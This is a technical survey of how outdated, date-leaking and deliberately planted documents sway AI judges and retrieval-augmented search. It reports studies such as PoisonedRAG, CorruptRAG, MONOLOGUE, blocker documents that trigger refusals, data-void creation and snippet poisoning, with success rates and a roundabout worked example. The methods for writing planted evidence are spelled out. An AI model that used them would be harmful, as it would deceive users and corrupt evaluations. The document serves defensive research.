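With no instruction to trust it, one outdated document turned 30% of a Llama model's currently correct answers into wrong ones, and 37% of a Qwen model's. An instruction to follow the document wherever it conflicted with prior knowledge raised these shares to 66% and 75%. A judge whose prompt tells it to rule on the retrieved evidence works under a similar instruction. GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers after reading one outdated document.

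### Preferring whatever looks newest

A developer might respond by favouring recent documents, but language models already tend to do so, sometimes for no good reason. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, tested seven models as rerankers. For each of 129 queries, a model ranked 100 passages by relevance. The researchers then gave the passages made-up publication dates one year apart, from 1926 for the top-ranked passage to 2025 for the lowest, and had the model rank them again.

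Every model moved newer-looking passages up the ranking. The average date of the top ten shifted by 0.8 to 4.8 years, and one passage moved 95 places. Reversing the whole list would have shifted that average by 90 years, so relevance still counted for far more than dates. Dates mattered more when passages were similarly relevant. The researchers took pairs of passages that human assessors had rated equally relevant, then dated the one the model had chosen 1980 and the other 2025. This reversed up to 25% of the choices, depending on the model.

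A model with this preference can still fall for an outdated document. It's easy to tell which of two documents has the later date, but when the judge has only one document, the date doesn't show whether the content still holds. Displayed dates are also poor evidence of freshness because, as Fang and colleagues point out, most updates to web pages are minor edits that reset the date without changing the substance. Ahmed and colleagues tried a reranker that combines relevance with recency. When the dates were accurate, it lowered the rate at which outdated documents overturned correct answers by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points. Without dates the gain was small, and wrong dates could move the outdated document up the ranking.

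### As-of dates and superseded documents

Ahmed and colleagues found something that works better than a publication date. For 50 of their reversals, official sources show when the old recommendation stopped applying. They gave four models the old document and changed only the date of the question, from a day when the recommendation was in force to a day after its withdrawal. The effect is:

G = R(in force) − R(withdrawn)

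R is the share of cases in which the model gives the old answer, so a perfect model has a G of 1. When the prompt gave only dates, G was small. Once the prompt also stated when the old evidence stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched answers correctly in all 50 cases. Llama-3.1-70B did so in 47 cases when the statement was in prose and in all 50 when it was in a small table. Smaller models improved less.

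A judge could use this in the roundabout case. Suppose the roundabout opened in March 2024, at a junction that had averaged 12 injury collisions a year, and the judge rules in September 2025. Its search returns three pages from the council's website.

| Page | Content | Status in September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Plan, 2023 | Forecasts 7 injury collisions a year | A forecast, though a website redesign has changed its displayed date to August 2025 |
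| Provisional report, October 2024 | 9 injury collisions in the first six months, against 6 at the old rate | Superseded |
| Revised report, June 2025 | 4 of those 9 happened at another junction, and the first full year had 8 | In force, and states that it replaces the provisional report |

A judge that relies on the page closest to its query, "injury collisions since the roundabout opened", may well pick the provisional report and rule that the advice turned out badly. A judge that relies on the most recent page picks the plan and treats its forecast as a result. That verdict is favourable, but it would have been the same if the roundabout had gone badly.

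Two rules fix this. The first sets an as-of date, here September 2025, for which the verdict must hold, and the judge accepts only figures collected between the opening and that date as evidence of the outcome. Under the second, the judge disregards any figure that its publisher has since replaced. Only the revised report satisfies both rules, and its figures, 8 collisions against 12, support a favourable verdict. If the as-of date were December 2024, the revised report would not yet exist, so the provisional report would be the best evidence and the judge should rule that injuries had gone up so far.

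*When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) tested two Qwen models and found that an obsolete fact could override a correction that the system had also retrieved. It recommends that systems with a memory retire superseded facts, give them less weight or mark them as inactive, while keeping a record of where they came from. Such a record would also help the roundabout judge. If the local newspaper once repeated the figure of nine collisions, the judge could trace that article to the withdrawn report and not count it as separate confirmation.

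The superseded-document rule works only if the judge knows that a replacement exists. *BlindToChange* (2026) reports that agents fail to search for relevant changes that the request doesn't mention, so the judge's instructions should tell it to look for later versions. Even then, the judge may read an old copy of the right page. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) tried to measure how often AI search services do this on 90 public pages, but the test worked only for Anthropic's service because the others didn't show what they had fetched or when. Attackers can also exploit the rule by planting a text that calls the true answer outdated.

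### Evidence from before and after the outcome

A document written before an outcome cannot show it, however good its source. A 2023 plan for a roundabout, for example, contains no information about what drivers did in 2024, so a judge asked how the roundabout turned out needs a later document. But if the judge is meant to work out the answer by itself, a later page that reports the result gives the answer away. This can happen, for example, when someone asks whether the advice was sound given what people knew in 2023, or when a developer uses old cases to test how well the judge predicts results.

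The usual safeguard is to search only for pages dated on or before the as-of date t. Tao, Li and Fan (2026), in *ForecastGym*, write the resulting evidence as:

E = {d ∈ S(Q, W_T) : date(d) ≤ t}

S(Q, W_T) is what the queries Q return from the web at a later time T. The date filter wrongly drops undated pages that were available at the earlier time, and only 36.8% of the documents that Tao and colleagues collected had a date. It also wrongly keeps pages with an early date whose text has since changed.

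El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested search engines' date filters on about 390 forecasting questions with known outcomes. On Google, at least one page contained major information from after the cutoff date for 71% of questions, and at least one gave the answer outright for 41%. On DuckDuckGo the figures were 81% and 55%. Some leaks came from pages that their owners keep updating, such as a missile database from 2017 that listed launches up to 2023. Others came from old articles with new headlines in a sidebar, or from pages that displayed the wrong date. A page could also hint at the answer by what it left out. For a question about whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024, a timeline of their conflict that ran to 2025 and listed no war suggested the answer.

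El Lahib and colleagues measured the effect on forecasts with the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the predicted probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The model gpt-oss-120b averaged 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with pages that leaked strong evidence or the answer.

Removing new text from old pages does not stop every leak of later information, because today's search engine still determines which old pages appear. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a search for "October 7" limited to the years before 2022. The top results are about conflict in the Middle East, although the date became associated with it only in 2023.

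*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) describes a stricter filter that replaces each Wikipedia page with its last revision before the cut-off and sends every other page to a model that judges whether the text was already public. That model sees neither the question nor the answer, so it can only judge the timing. Tao and colleagues avoid the problem by saving search results every two days while a question is still open. When they repeated the searches for 60 questions after the outcomes were known, with date filters on, the results effectively revealed the outcome for between 43% and 92% of questions, depending on the search service. The figure for the saved results was 10%, including some false alarms. But this method requires someone to start saving results before the outcome, and probably nobody did that for the roundabout.

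Leaks can also come from the test itself. If a developer checks a judge on past cases with published verdicts, the judge may simply find them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, studied this with medical exam questions and distinguished three levels of contamination:

- **Benchmark metadata leakage:** the search results include addresses that point to the test or to sites that host such tests.
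- **Question-context leakage:** a retrieved page contains the wording of the question or its specific context, but not the answer.
- **Explicit answer leakage:** a retrieved page contains both the question and the correct answer.

The rates varied widely among the six sets of questions. The main agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, found explicit answers to 24% of the questions in MedMCQA, an older collection, but to fewer than 3% in MedQA. Only explicit answers reliably helped. On MedMCQA, the agent's accuracy rose from 19.3% just before it found an explicit answer to 79.5% one step later. After metadata leakage, accuracy fell from 27.7% to 16.6%. The "before" figures are somewhat too low because Wang and colleagues counted a step with no answer as wrong.

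They estimate that contamination inflates scores by up to 4 percentage points. The largest gap was on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, where the agent scored 24.8% overall and 20.8% on the 77 uncontaminated questions. But the agent found explicit answers to only three of the 149, which could add two points at most. The comparison assumes that the contaminated and uncontaminated questions were equally hard, so differences in difficulty may explain the rest of the gap.

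A high leakage rate does not always inflate scores by much. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, and scored 99%. With web search turned off, it still scored 97%.

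## How does poisoning a document store work?

Careless and outdated pages reach a judge by chance, but an attacker needs a planted document to reach the judge on a specific question and lead it to a specific verdict. PoisonedRAG (Zou et al., preprint 2024, USENIX Security 2025) formalized these two requirements, and most later attacks on document stores build on them.

### The two conditions

Let Q be the target question, R the answer the attacker wants, and D the store. E_k(Q; D) stands for the k texts in D with the highest similarity scores S(Q, T). A planted text P meets the retrieval condition if it makes the top k once it is in the store:

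P ∈ E_k(Q; D ∪ {P})

Ties aside, a planted text P is among the k documents retrieved whenever fewer than k genuine texts score higher than it. Suppose the roundabout judge retrieves five documents, and the best genuine ones score 0.81, 0.78, 0.74, 0.70 and 0.65. A planted text that scores 0.68 ranks fifth and replaces the genuine document that scored 0.65.

The generation condition is that a language model gives the target answer after reading P alone:

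LLM(Q, {P}) = R

In the real system, the model reads P alongside the other texts the retriever returns. The attacker can't see those texts, so Zou and colleagues test P by itself. They assume that a text that misleads a model on its own is more likely to mislead it alongside others.

### Why the planted text has two parts

The conditions can conflict, as with the texts that repeated the question but gave no answer. Zou and colleagues therefore join two pieces, P = S ⊕ I, where S gets the text retrieved and I supplies the false answer.

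GPT-4 first writes I, a text of about 30 words that supports the target answer. A model then answers the question with only I as context. If the model gives a different answer, GPT-4 tries again. This took fewer than three attempts on average.

The first piece depends on what the attacker knows about the retriever. An attacker who knows nothing about it sets S equal to the question, since few texts will be closer to a question than the question itself. An attacker who has the retriever's parameters can start from the question and swap words to raise the score of the whole text:

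S = argmax over S′ of Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(S′ ⊕ I))

The swaps take about 26 seconds per text and leave the opening partly garbled. They raised the share of retrieved texts that were planted from 96% to 100% on one set of questions and from 89% to 94% on another, but success rates hardly improved, and for one model the rate fell from 91% to 74%. Keeping a retriever secret therefore protects a judge very little. Zou and colleagues suspect that the swaps don't help more because they damage the meaning, and because an intact question helps to persuade the model. The second suspicion fits Wan and colleagues' finding that a passage wins more often when it opens by stating that it is about the question.

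### Results on stores of millions of texts

Zou and colleagues attacked 100 questions from each of three collections. The stores for Natural Questions and HotpotQA come from Wikipedia and hold 2.7 million and 5.2 million texts. The store for MS-MARCO holds 8.8 million texts from web pages. GPT-4 made up a wrong answer to each question, and the researchers planted five texts per question in a system that retrieves five. These are the attack success rates when the attacker did not know the retriever:

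| Model | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 | 97% | 99% | 91% |
| GPT-4 | 97% | 93% | 92% |
| GPT-3.5 | 92% | 98% | 89% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 97% | 98% | 96% |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 95% | 98% | 91% |
| Vicuna-7B | 88% | 94% | 89% |
| Vicuna-13B | 95% | 97% | 92% |
| Vicuna-33B | 91% | 96% | 89% |

The size of the store gave no protection, because a planted text competes only with the few texts closest to the question. In a store of 21 million Wikipedia passages, the attack still succeeded on 94% to 100% of the questions.

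The rates are so high partly because planted texts made up 89% to 100% of what the retriever gave the models. When Zou and colleagues varied the number of planted texts among the five retrieved, the attack succeeded on 44% to 54% of questions with one planted text, 78% to 84% with three, and at least 99% with five. A text that is enough to mislead a model on its own therefore fails about half the time when it appears with four ordinary documents. The research agents that Zhu and colleagues tested were much less sensitive to the number of planted documents. One likely reason for the difference is that when a system retrieves a fixed number of texts, each extra planted text also displaces a genuine one.

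Other attacks in the same test failed because they met only one of the conditions. Strings of characters optimised to resemble the question made up 99% of the retrieved texts on Natural Questions, but the system gave the attacker's answer only 1% of the time. The retriever never picked strings optimised to steer the language model. False passages without the question in front did reasonably well on Natural Questions and succeeded every time on HotpotQA, because the retriever there picked 99% of them anyway. An attacker needs to put the question in front only where genuine documents would otherwise outrank the false passages.

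The attack succeeds less often when a judge words its search differently from the question the attacker targeted. When GPT-4 rephrased the questions before retrieval, success with PaLM 2 fell from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions, from 99% to 93% on HotpotQA and from 91% to 79% on MS-MARCO. Against an agent that decides what to search for, it fell further, to 72%, 58% and 52% on the same datasets. Judges that run as agents are therefore harder to fool, but the attack still succeeded more than half the time.

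In a test close to judging, Zou and colleagues had the system label 100 claims from FEVER, a fact-checking collection, as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. The system gave the attacker's label on 97% of them, though it would have made some of those errors anyway because it had only three labels to choose from. The prompt also asked whether the retrieved texts supported the claim, so a model that based its label on five planted texts was following its instructions. A judge with a similar prompt would have the same defect. *Fact2Fiction* (2025) later introduced an attack designed specifically for fact-checking agents.

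### From five documents to one

The PoisonedRAG tests used eight models, all from 2023 or earlier, and planted five texts per question, which is a lot. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) checked how many of the top five texts a system retrieves normally support the right answer. For most of 50 questions from Natural Questions, fewer than three did, so five planted texts easily outnumber them. The researchers then limited the attacker to one text per question.

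The CorruptRAG attack keeps the question as the first part of the planted text but changes the second part, which now asserts the false answer and describes the true one as outdated. Other documents in the prompt still give the true answer, but the planted text gives the model a reason to discount them. The attacker has to know the true answer, which is usually easy to find.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and three versions of GPT-4, including GPT-4o. With one planted text per question, CorruptRAG succeeded on 84% to 98% of questions, depending on the model and the question set, while the black-box form of PoisonedRAG succeeded on 52% to 83%. Retrieving as many as 30 documents had little effect on CorruptRAG's success rate. A detector built to find injected commands caught 95% of ordinary prompt injections but only 10% of CorruptRAG's texts.

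CorruptRAG comes in two versions. The first fills in a fixed template, which can fail when someone asks about the same fact in another form. In one example, the planted text misleads a system about which century it is, but the system still answers correctly when a user asks whether it is the 19th. In the second version, a language model rewrites the template as ordinary prose so that the false claim also affects answers to related questions. Affecting related questions matters for AI judges because they often turn an open question into a yes-or-no one.

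*One Shot Dominance* (2025) presents AuthChain, a different attack with the same goal. It supports the false answer with a chain of invented evidence and a reference to an authority.

*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) combined the two ideas in a short story about how knowledge changed. The planted text acknowledges the accepted answer, invents events that overturned it and lists institutions that now agree on the new one. The attack succeeded on 61% to 91% of questions, but the stores were tiny. The Natural Questions store held 100 planted documents and at most 127 genuine ones. The MS-MARCO store held 9,139 genuine documents, and success there was 61% to 63%. The study's results on rank are more useful. On Natural Questions, a planted document ranked first for 90% of questions under PoisonedRAG and 47% under ToxicRAG, yet ToxicRAG succeeded more than twice as often with LLaMA-3-8B.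 A planted document in the top five can therefore succeed even from fourth place if its text counters the genuine documents retrieved with it.

### Conceding the true answer

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues took this approach further in *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (October 2026) and tested it on full stores of millions of passages. In their attack, MONOLOGUE, the attacker first asks the target system six questions to learn which sources it trusts and which details it can't confirm. The attacker then writes a passage of about 40 words, which says that records used to show the true answer and reports an invented correction. The attacker uses models on their own computer to test and revise the passage, then plants it once.

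One planted passage said that studio records had listed 23 episodes for the fourth season of the television series *Chicago Fire*, but that later records confirmed 24. Llama-3.1-8B accepted the correction even though the passage dated the first records to January 2013, more than two years before the season began.

Zhao and colleagues reran the earlier attacks with one document each. They counted an attack as successful only when the answer endorsed the false claim, which is a stricter criterion than the original PoisonedRAG count. The last column averages the results for four models over the three question sets.

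| Attack | Natural Questions, Llama-3.1-8B | HotpotQA, Llama-3.1-8B | MS-MARCO, Llama-3.1-8B | Mean, four models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 34% | 33% | 14% | 26.8% |
| Prompt injection | 49% | 56% | 48% | 41.4% |
| AuthChain | 58% | 63% | 33% | 52.6% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten version | 65% | 49% | 60% | 55.6% |
| MONOLOGUE | 82% | 82% | 40% | 60.4% |

With one planted document, the original attack does poorly on these models, but its successors work more than half the time on average. MONOLOGUE leads overall, but AuthChain did slightly better on all three question sets with Gemma 4, the newest of the four models.

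Variations on the passage help explain why MONOLOGUE works. On Natural Questions, the full version succeeded 82% of the time. A version that told the same story of a correction but flatly denied the true answer reached 73%, a difference that could be due to chance. One that never mentioned the true answer reached 60%, and a bare assertion of the false answer reached 55%. Mentioning the true answer and explaining it away seems to make the attack succeed more often, probably because the model is about to read that answer in the other documents.

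The six preliminary questions added little. Without them, the attack's success rate was 73% instead of 82% on Natural Questions, 77% instead of 82% on HotpotQA, and 41% instead of 40% on MS-MARCO. None of these differences was statistically significant. A judge that outsiders can't query is therefore not much safer from this kind of attack.

All four models are open-weight and have at most 70 billion parameters. Stronger models may resist better, but Zhu and colleagues tested larger and more recent models and found that a single planted document was often enough.

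These attacks exploit the rule that a judge should disregard superseded figures. For example, a planted page could claim that a later audit had replaced the council's revised collision report. Since the rule covers only replacements by the original publisher, the judge can look for the correction on the council's website and ignore announcements elsewhere. An attacker would then have to get the false correction into the council's own records.

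### Documents that prevent an answer

An attacker can also plant a document to stop a system from answering. Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024), in *Machine Against the RAG*, studied blocker documents, which make a system decline to answer a question it could otherwise answer. The system may reply that it lacks information, or that an answer would be unsafe or misleading. Shafran et al. suggest that a business could use a blocker document to keep bad reviews out of an AI summary. A refusal attracts less suspicion than a false answer, because models often refuse for ordinary reasons and a refusal contains no claim to check.

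In this attack, the attacker controls one document, can edit it repeatedly and can query the system, but does not know which models the system uses. The document opens with the target question, followed by a string of 50 tokens (words or word fragments). The attacker changes the tokens one at a time, keeping whichever change moves the system's reply closest to a refusal. Testing 32 candidates per round for an average of 160 rounds takes roughly 5,000 queries per document.

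The retriever selected more than 97% of the blockers. Across six open-weight models, the blockers stopped 28% to 73% of the answers the system had given before they were added. Models with higher scores on an established safety benchmark tended to be more vulnerable, perhaps because such benchmarks reward readiness to refuse.

This method is less suited to attacking a private judge. The attacker needs thousands of replies from the target, and blockers made for one model stopped at most 19% of answers from another. In a test on ten questions, blockers optimised directly against GPT-4o stopped only one from being answered. A blocker written by GPT-4 needs no replies from the target, but its success rate ranged from 1% to 53%. All these models are now old, and a judge like the one in *CruxBench* may be easier to stop with a single contrary article.

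The damage from a missing verdict depends on how the developer handles it. Suppose a policy gives 100 answers, 70 good and 30 bad, and the judge would rule correctly on all of them. If blockers prevent a verdict on 20 of the bad answers and the developer drops those cases, the policy's score rises from 70% to 87.5% (70 out of 80), even though the judge has made no wrong ruling. The guarantee that Badshah and colleagues give does not cover this problem, because it applies only to the error rate among verdicts the judge issues. If the developer instead scores a missing verdict as a failure, the policy gains nothing, but a rival could use blockers to lower its score. A developer should therefore track which items go without a verdict and look for the document that caused the judge to abstain.

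### Who can write to the store?

The researchers in these experiments put the planted text in the store themselves, so every success rate applies only once the text is there. Lu and colleagues state that their study does not cover whether a real system would allow this. An attack that succeeds 90% of the time in the laboratory would succeed 9% of the time if only one planted document in ten got into the store and stayed there.

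The assumption is easiest to defend for stores built from pages that anyone can edit. Shafran and colleagues list Wikipedia, Reddit, social media and review sites, along with customer feedback that a company keeps in its own system. Even there, a site may notice a batch of similar reviews from new accounts, so an attack that needs one document instead of five is more realistic.

An attack through Wikipedia also depends on timing. The estimate of how much of Wikipedia an attacker could edit comes from research on poisoning training data, where a false edit only has to last until somebody copies the encyclopedia. If a judge reads the live site, the edit has to last until the judge searches, and other editors may remove it first. If the judge uses a stored copy, any false edit in it remains until the developer replaces the copy, even if Wikipedia's editors correct the page within an hour.

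Outsiders can get documents into shared folders and company archives even without an account, because staff file what outsiders send them. The council's archive would probably contain letters from residents and the builder's completion report, which includes the builder's own claims. A judge that saw the builder's name on the report could allow for that. But a store usually cuts documents into short passages, and if it doesn't keep the author's name with each one, the builder's claim looks like the council's.

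Xu and colleagues add that poisoned content can also enter through a system's memory and persist across sessions. A judge that saves notes on past cases and retrieves them later could keep using a false figure even after someone deletes the page it came from.

Owners of a document store are unlikely to notice a planted text by asking ordinary questions. Zou and colleagues asked 1,000 untargeted questions, and planted texts appeared in the results for 0.3% of them. Zhao and colleagues planted 100 documents at once, and none appeared in the top five results for 100 unrelated questions.

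The assumption doesn't hold if a developer fills the store from vetted sources and closes it before anyone knows what the judge will have to decide, because an attacker then can't tailor a document to the question. A closed store works for a judge of settled facts, such as the boiling point of a solvent, but not for a judge of outcomes, because the evidence on how the roundabout turned out appears only after the council has taken the advice. The store therefore has to stay open while the builder, the councillors and the developer of the policy know what the question will be and have a reason to influence the answer.

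## Can outsiders plant evidence through search engines and public websites?

A judge that searches the open web has no document store that an attacker could write to directly. The attacker has to publish a page, wait for a search engine to index it, and hope that it ranks high enough for the judge to read. The experiments on document stores did not include these steps.

Companies already pay for help with generative engine optimization, the practice of writing and placing web content so that AI search systems retrieve and cite it. A company can use it to promote a real product, but an attacker can use the same methods to plant false evidence.

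### One article on a personal website

The BBC reporter Thomas Germain tried the simplest version of this attack in February 2026 and described it in *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*. Germain spent 20 minutes writing an article for a personal website about the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs. The article ranked Germain first and cited an invented championship in South Dakota as proof. According to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026), Google's Gemini, its AI Overviews and ChatGPT were repeating the claim within a day, but Anthropic's Claude was not.

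The subject made this easy. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that Google's data show a flat line for searches on the subject, so the article had almost no competition. A Business Insider reporter then published a rival article about a later contest, but the chatbot still named Germain as champion. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain suggested that the first claim had too much of a head start. By then, several blog posts had repeated it, as had the BBC article that called it false. A correction that restates a false claim may therefore help keep it in search results.

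### Posting on the sites that AI search already cites

A single hoax doesn't show how often such attacks work. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, measured this on ten AI search platforms, including ChatGPT, Google AI, Perplexity and six Chinese services. They first put 120 questions to each platform to see which websites it cites. The answers contained 17,211 citations to 6,356 domains. The 20 most cited domains' share of a platform's citations ranged from 20.5% on DeepSeek to 70.8% on Baidu's Wenxin. The most cited site also varied, with Reddit first on Google AI, for example, and YouTube first on Perplexity.

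On average, 8.2 of each platform's ten most cited domains accepted content from ordinary users. Liu and colleagues tried to open accounts and post on 22 such sites. Both steps were easy or moderately difficult at 15 of them, and 18 reviewed new posts within minutes or with no visible delay. Reddit was one of the harder sites, because many communities require a new account to earn points from other users first, and moderators delete many posts. One company decides which pages to cite and another decides who may write them, a mismatch the researchers call a citation-governance gap.

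The researchers then published one article on each of nine frequently cited sites for each of three topics: an invented concept, an invented product and a matter of opinion that people already discussed online. The articles contained made-up phrases and figures, called markers, that the researchers would recognise if an answer repeated them. Within seven days, eight of the ten platforms had cited an article on the invented concept at least once. Across all three topics, 17.5% of 1,004 responses cited one of the articles, and 7.5% repeated a marker.

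In a replication with ten more invented topics and three posts on each, 680 of 2,100 responses (32.4%) cited a planted post and 604 (28.8%) contained a marker. Results varied widely by topic. No platform cited the posts on one topic, while eight cited those on another.

The choice of website mattered more than the number of posts. Liu and colleagues wrote five pairs of matching articles about little-known places, and put one article from each pair on a site that AI search often cites and the other on a site that it rarely or never cites. In all five pairs, the article on the often-cited site appeared in answers first. The most successful of the rarely cited sites needed 20 posts before any platform cited one. On a WordPress site that the researchers hosted themselves, 40 posts were not cited within a week.

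Deleting a planted page does not immediately remove it from AI search. The researchers took down their articles after 11 days, and some platforms were still citing them four days later. If a judge relies on a planted page, anyone who later checks the verdict may find only a dead link, so the judge should save a copy of what it read.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could hire someone to do the work. They found 13 companies that offer generative engine optimization and paid one provider $14 to promote an invented research topic. The provider published 13 posts on five websites within 28 minutes, using accounts that had previously posted about unrelated businesses. Within another hour, ByteDance's assistant Doubao had cited one of the posts and repeated its markers. This was one purchase on a topic with no competing pages, so it doesn't show how often the service works.

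### Five ways to make a data void

The hot-dog hoax and most of the Fudan topics exploited data voids, which are queries that reliable sources hardly cover. An attacker can look for a void or make one. In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) tested five ways of making one that the researchers Golebiewski and boyd had described for ordinary search engines. The middle column gives examples from the 2026 experiment, and the last column applies each method to the roundabout.

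| Method | Example from the experiment | Roundabout version |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking news: publish before reliable reports appear | A false explanation of why small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow are red | A page about a crash at the junction, posted before the police release any details |
| New term: coin a phrase that only the attacker's pages use | "Algorithmic sanctuary zones", places with no sensors or tracking | A brand name for the design that appears only on the builder's website |
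| Outdated term: give new content to a phrase others have dropped | "Heart balm actions", old lawsuits over emotional harm, presented as a new protection for pregnant women | A page that uses the junction's old name, which official reports no longer mention |
| Fragmented concept: rename something familiar so that searches miss the existing material | "Dual proof login shielding" for two-factor authentication | "Circular priority junction" for roundabout |
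| Problematic query: answer a loaded question that reliable sources ignore | Why governments use 5G towers to push people into rural areas | Why the council is hiding deaths at the roundabout |

Guerra and colleagues, at New York University Abu Dhabi, made 56 voids of these kinds and published one page on the live web for each. After 25 days they asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about every void in a neutral, an excited and a skeptical tone, which gave 504 responses. They counted an attempt as successful if the response cited the page, used its content without a citation or listed it among its sources. 31% of the attempts succeeded, nearly all of them by getting the page cited.

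The choice of website again had the largest effect. Pages on an established site, more than six years old, appeared in 56% of responses. Pages on new sites that the researchers submitted to Google appeared in 29%, and pages on new sites left for search engines to discover never appeared. A similar difference may explain why Germain's personal website worked and the Fudan team's WordPress site did not. However, the old site's advantage came mainly from Gemini and Sonar Pro. Pages on the submitted new sites appeared in ChatGPT's responses about as often as pages on the old one.

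Breaking-news voids had the highest odds of success and problematic queries the lowest, possibly because loaded questions make models more cautious. Guerra and colleagues had found that ChatGPT was more likely to retrieve and cite pages with technical terms, statistics and references when it answered hard research questions. In the voids, these features made no detectable difference, since an attacker has little need to write a better page when hardly any other page matches the query. However, only ten pages lacked the features, so a small effect could have gone unnoticed.

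Of the 149 responses that cited or used a planted page, only 26.8% included a warning or expressed any doubt. Skeptical questions raised the share to 53.8% for ChatGPT and 29.4% for Gemini, but did not reliably keep the page out of the response. A developer who tells a judge to be skeptical might therefore get more cautious verdicts that still rely on the planted page.

### Adding a sentence to a page that already ranks

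An attacker can avoid having to get a new page ranked by adding text to a page that search engines already return. This works on pages with user-generated content, which ordinary account holders can write or edit. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, looked for such pages that repeatedly appear in search results. The Cornell Tech team ran 176 questions on 11 topics, such as cancelling a Comcast subscription or finding a good brunch, through three open-source research agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. Between 17% and 23% of the pages the agents retrieved were user-generated, most of them on Reddit.

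For a page u and a set Q of related questions, the researchers define recurrence as the share of the questions for which agent A retrieves the page:

ρ_A(u; Q) = (1/|Q|) Σ 1[u ∈ R_A(q)], summed over the questions q in Q

R_A(q) is the set of pages that the agent retrieves for question q. OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a product-comparison group, so that video had a recurrence of 1. An attacker who edits a page with high recurrence doesn't need to know how anyone will phrase the question or which searches the agent will run. This weakens a protection that agents had against PoisonedRAG, whose planted texts each matched one specific question.

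Zhang and colleagues emulated the attack with software that intercepted the agents' search results, without changing any real page. If the real results included the chosen page, the software added about 13 words to its search snippet, such as a recommendation for a nonexistent Mexican restaurant near Austin. Otherwise, it left the results unchanged.

These are the results when the researchers altered a single page per topic:

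| | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent retrieved the altered page | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| Report cited the altered page | 60.6% | 55.2% | 34.4% |
| Report mentioned the invented item | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |
| Report mentioned it, given retrieval | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |

The figures in the last row, 38% to 51%, measure mentions and cover only runs in which the page came up, although the paper's summary gives them as the rate at which reports cited the planted text. The citation figures are a poor measure of influence because an agent may cite a page for its genuine content.

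Longer pages weakened the attack only a little. When the agents read whole Reddit threads with about 130 planted words at the end, those words made up at most 4% of the retrieved text. The agents' reports still mentioned the invented item in 30% to 53% of the runs that retrieved an altered thread.

The attack's success also depended on the topic. When agents retrieved the targeted page, between 45% and 100% of their reports recommended an invented roadside-assistance service, depending on the agent, but no more than 30% recommended an invented cryptocurrency. The attack failed for weight-loss supplements because the agents did not retrieve the targeted page. In a separate test on 460 questions about supplements with little evidence behind them, Co-STORM recommended a nonexistent compound 10% of the time.

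The emulation doesn't account for moderators deleting the added comment before anyone retrieves it, or for a search engine choosing other words for its snippet. All three agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model that is now old. On the other hand, the researchers always put their text at the end, where it is least likely to have an effect. People also seem to attempt this in practice. After a draft of the paper came out, moderators of supplement forums said they were already dealing with such posts, and they tightened their rules.

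Commercial agents differ greatly in how exposed they are. On the same 176 questions, 12.1% of Gemini Deep Research's citations were to user-generated pages, compared with 0.4% (3 of 748) for OpenAI's agent. A developer can block such pages entirely, but a judge assessing the roundabout would then miss complaints from people who drive through it.

### Similar rates for different things

| Test | What the attacker does | Subject of the questions | What counts as success | Rate |
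|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, main test | Publishes 27 articles on often-cited sites | Invented concept, invented product, matter of opinion | Response cites an article | 17.5% |
| Liu and colleagues, replication | Publishes three posts per topic on often-cited sites | Ten invented topics | Response cites a post | 32.4% |
| Guerra and colleagues | Publishes one page per void | 56 voids | Response cites, uses or lists the page | 31.0% |
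| Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov | Adds about 13 words to one existing page (emulated) | 11 consumer topics | Report mentions the invented item | 21.7% to 37.1% |

The first three rows come from the live web, so they include every obstacle that a real attacker would face. But a response can cite a planted page without stating its claim as true. For example, after Perplexity first found the Fudan team's articles, 37.1% of its responses about the invented concept cited one of them, but none repeated a marker. The Cornell Tech figure comes closer to measuring influence, but the task was easier. Adding an invented restaurant to a list of real ones contradicts nothing, whereas a judge checking an invented collision figure may find the council's own figures, which contradict it.

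None of these rates should be assumed to hold for well-covered subjects, because an invented topic makes the attack easier. The planted page has no competition in the search results, no other page contradicts it, and the question contains the words that the attacker wrote the page to match. Researchers use invented topics because a phrase that did not exist before must have come from the planted page if it appears in an answer, and because a false claim about an imaginary concept is unlikely to hurt anyone.

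The Fudan results suggest how large this advantage is. Of the 176 responses that cited an article in the main test, 129 were about the invented concept, 31 about the invented product and only 16 about the matter of opinion. Once a platform had cited an article, it did so again in 62.9% of later responses on the concept and 18.8% of those on the opinion topic. The share of responses with a marker fell from 32.2% to 3.5%. Liu and colleagues caution that the topics also differed in other ways, such as the kind of question asked, so existing coverage may not explain the whole gap.

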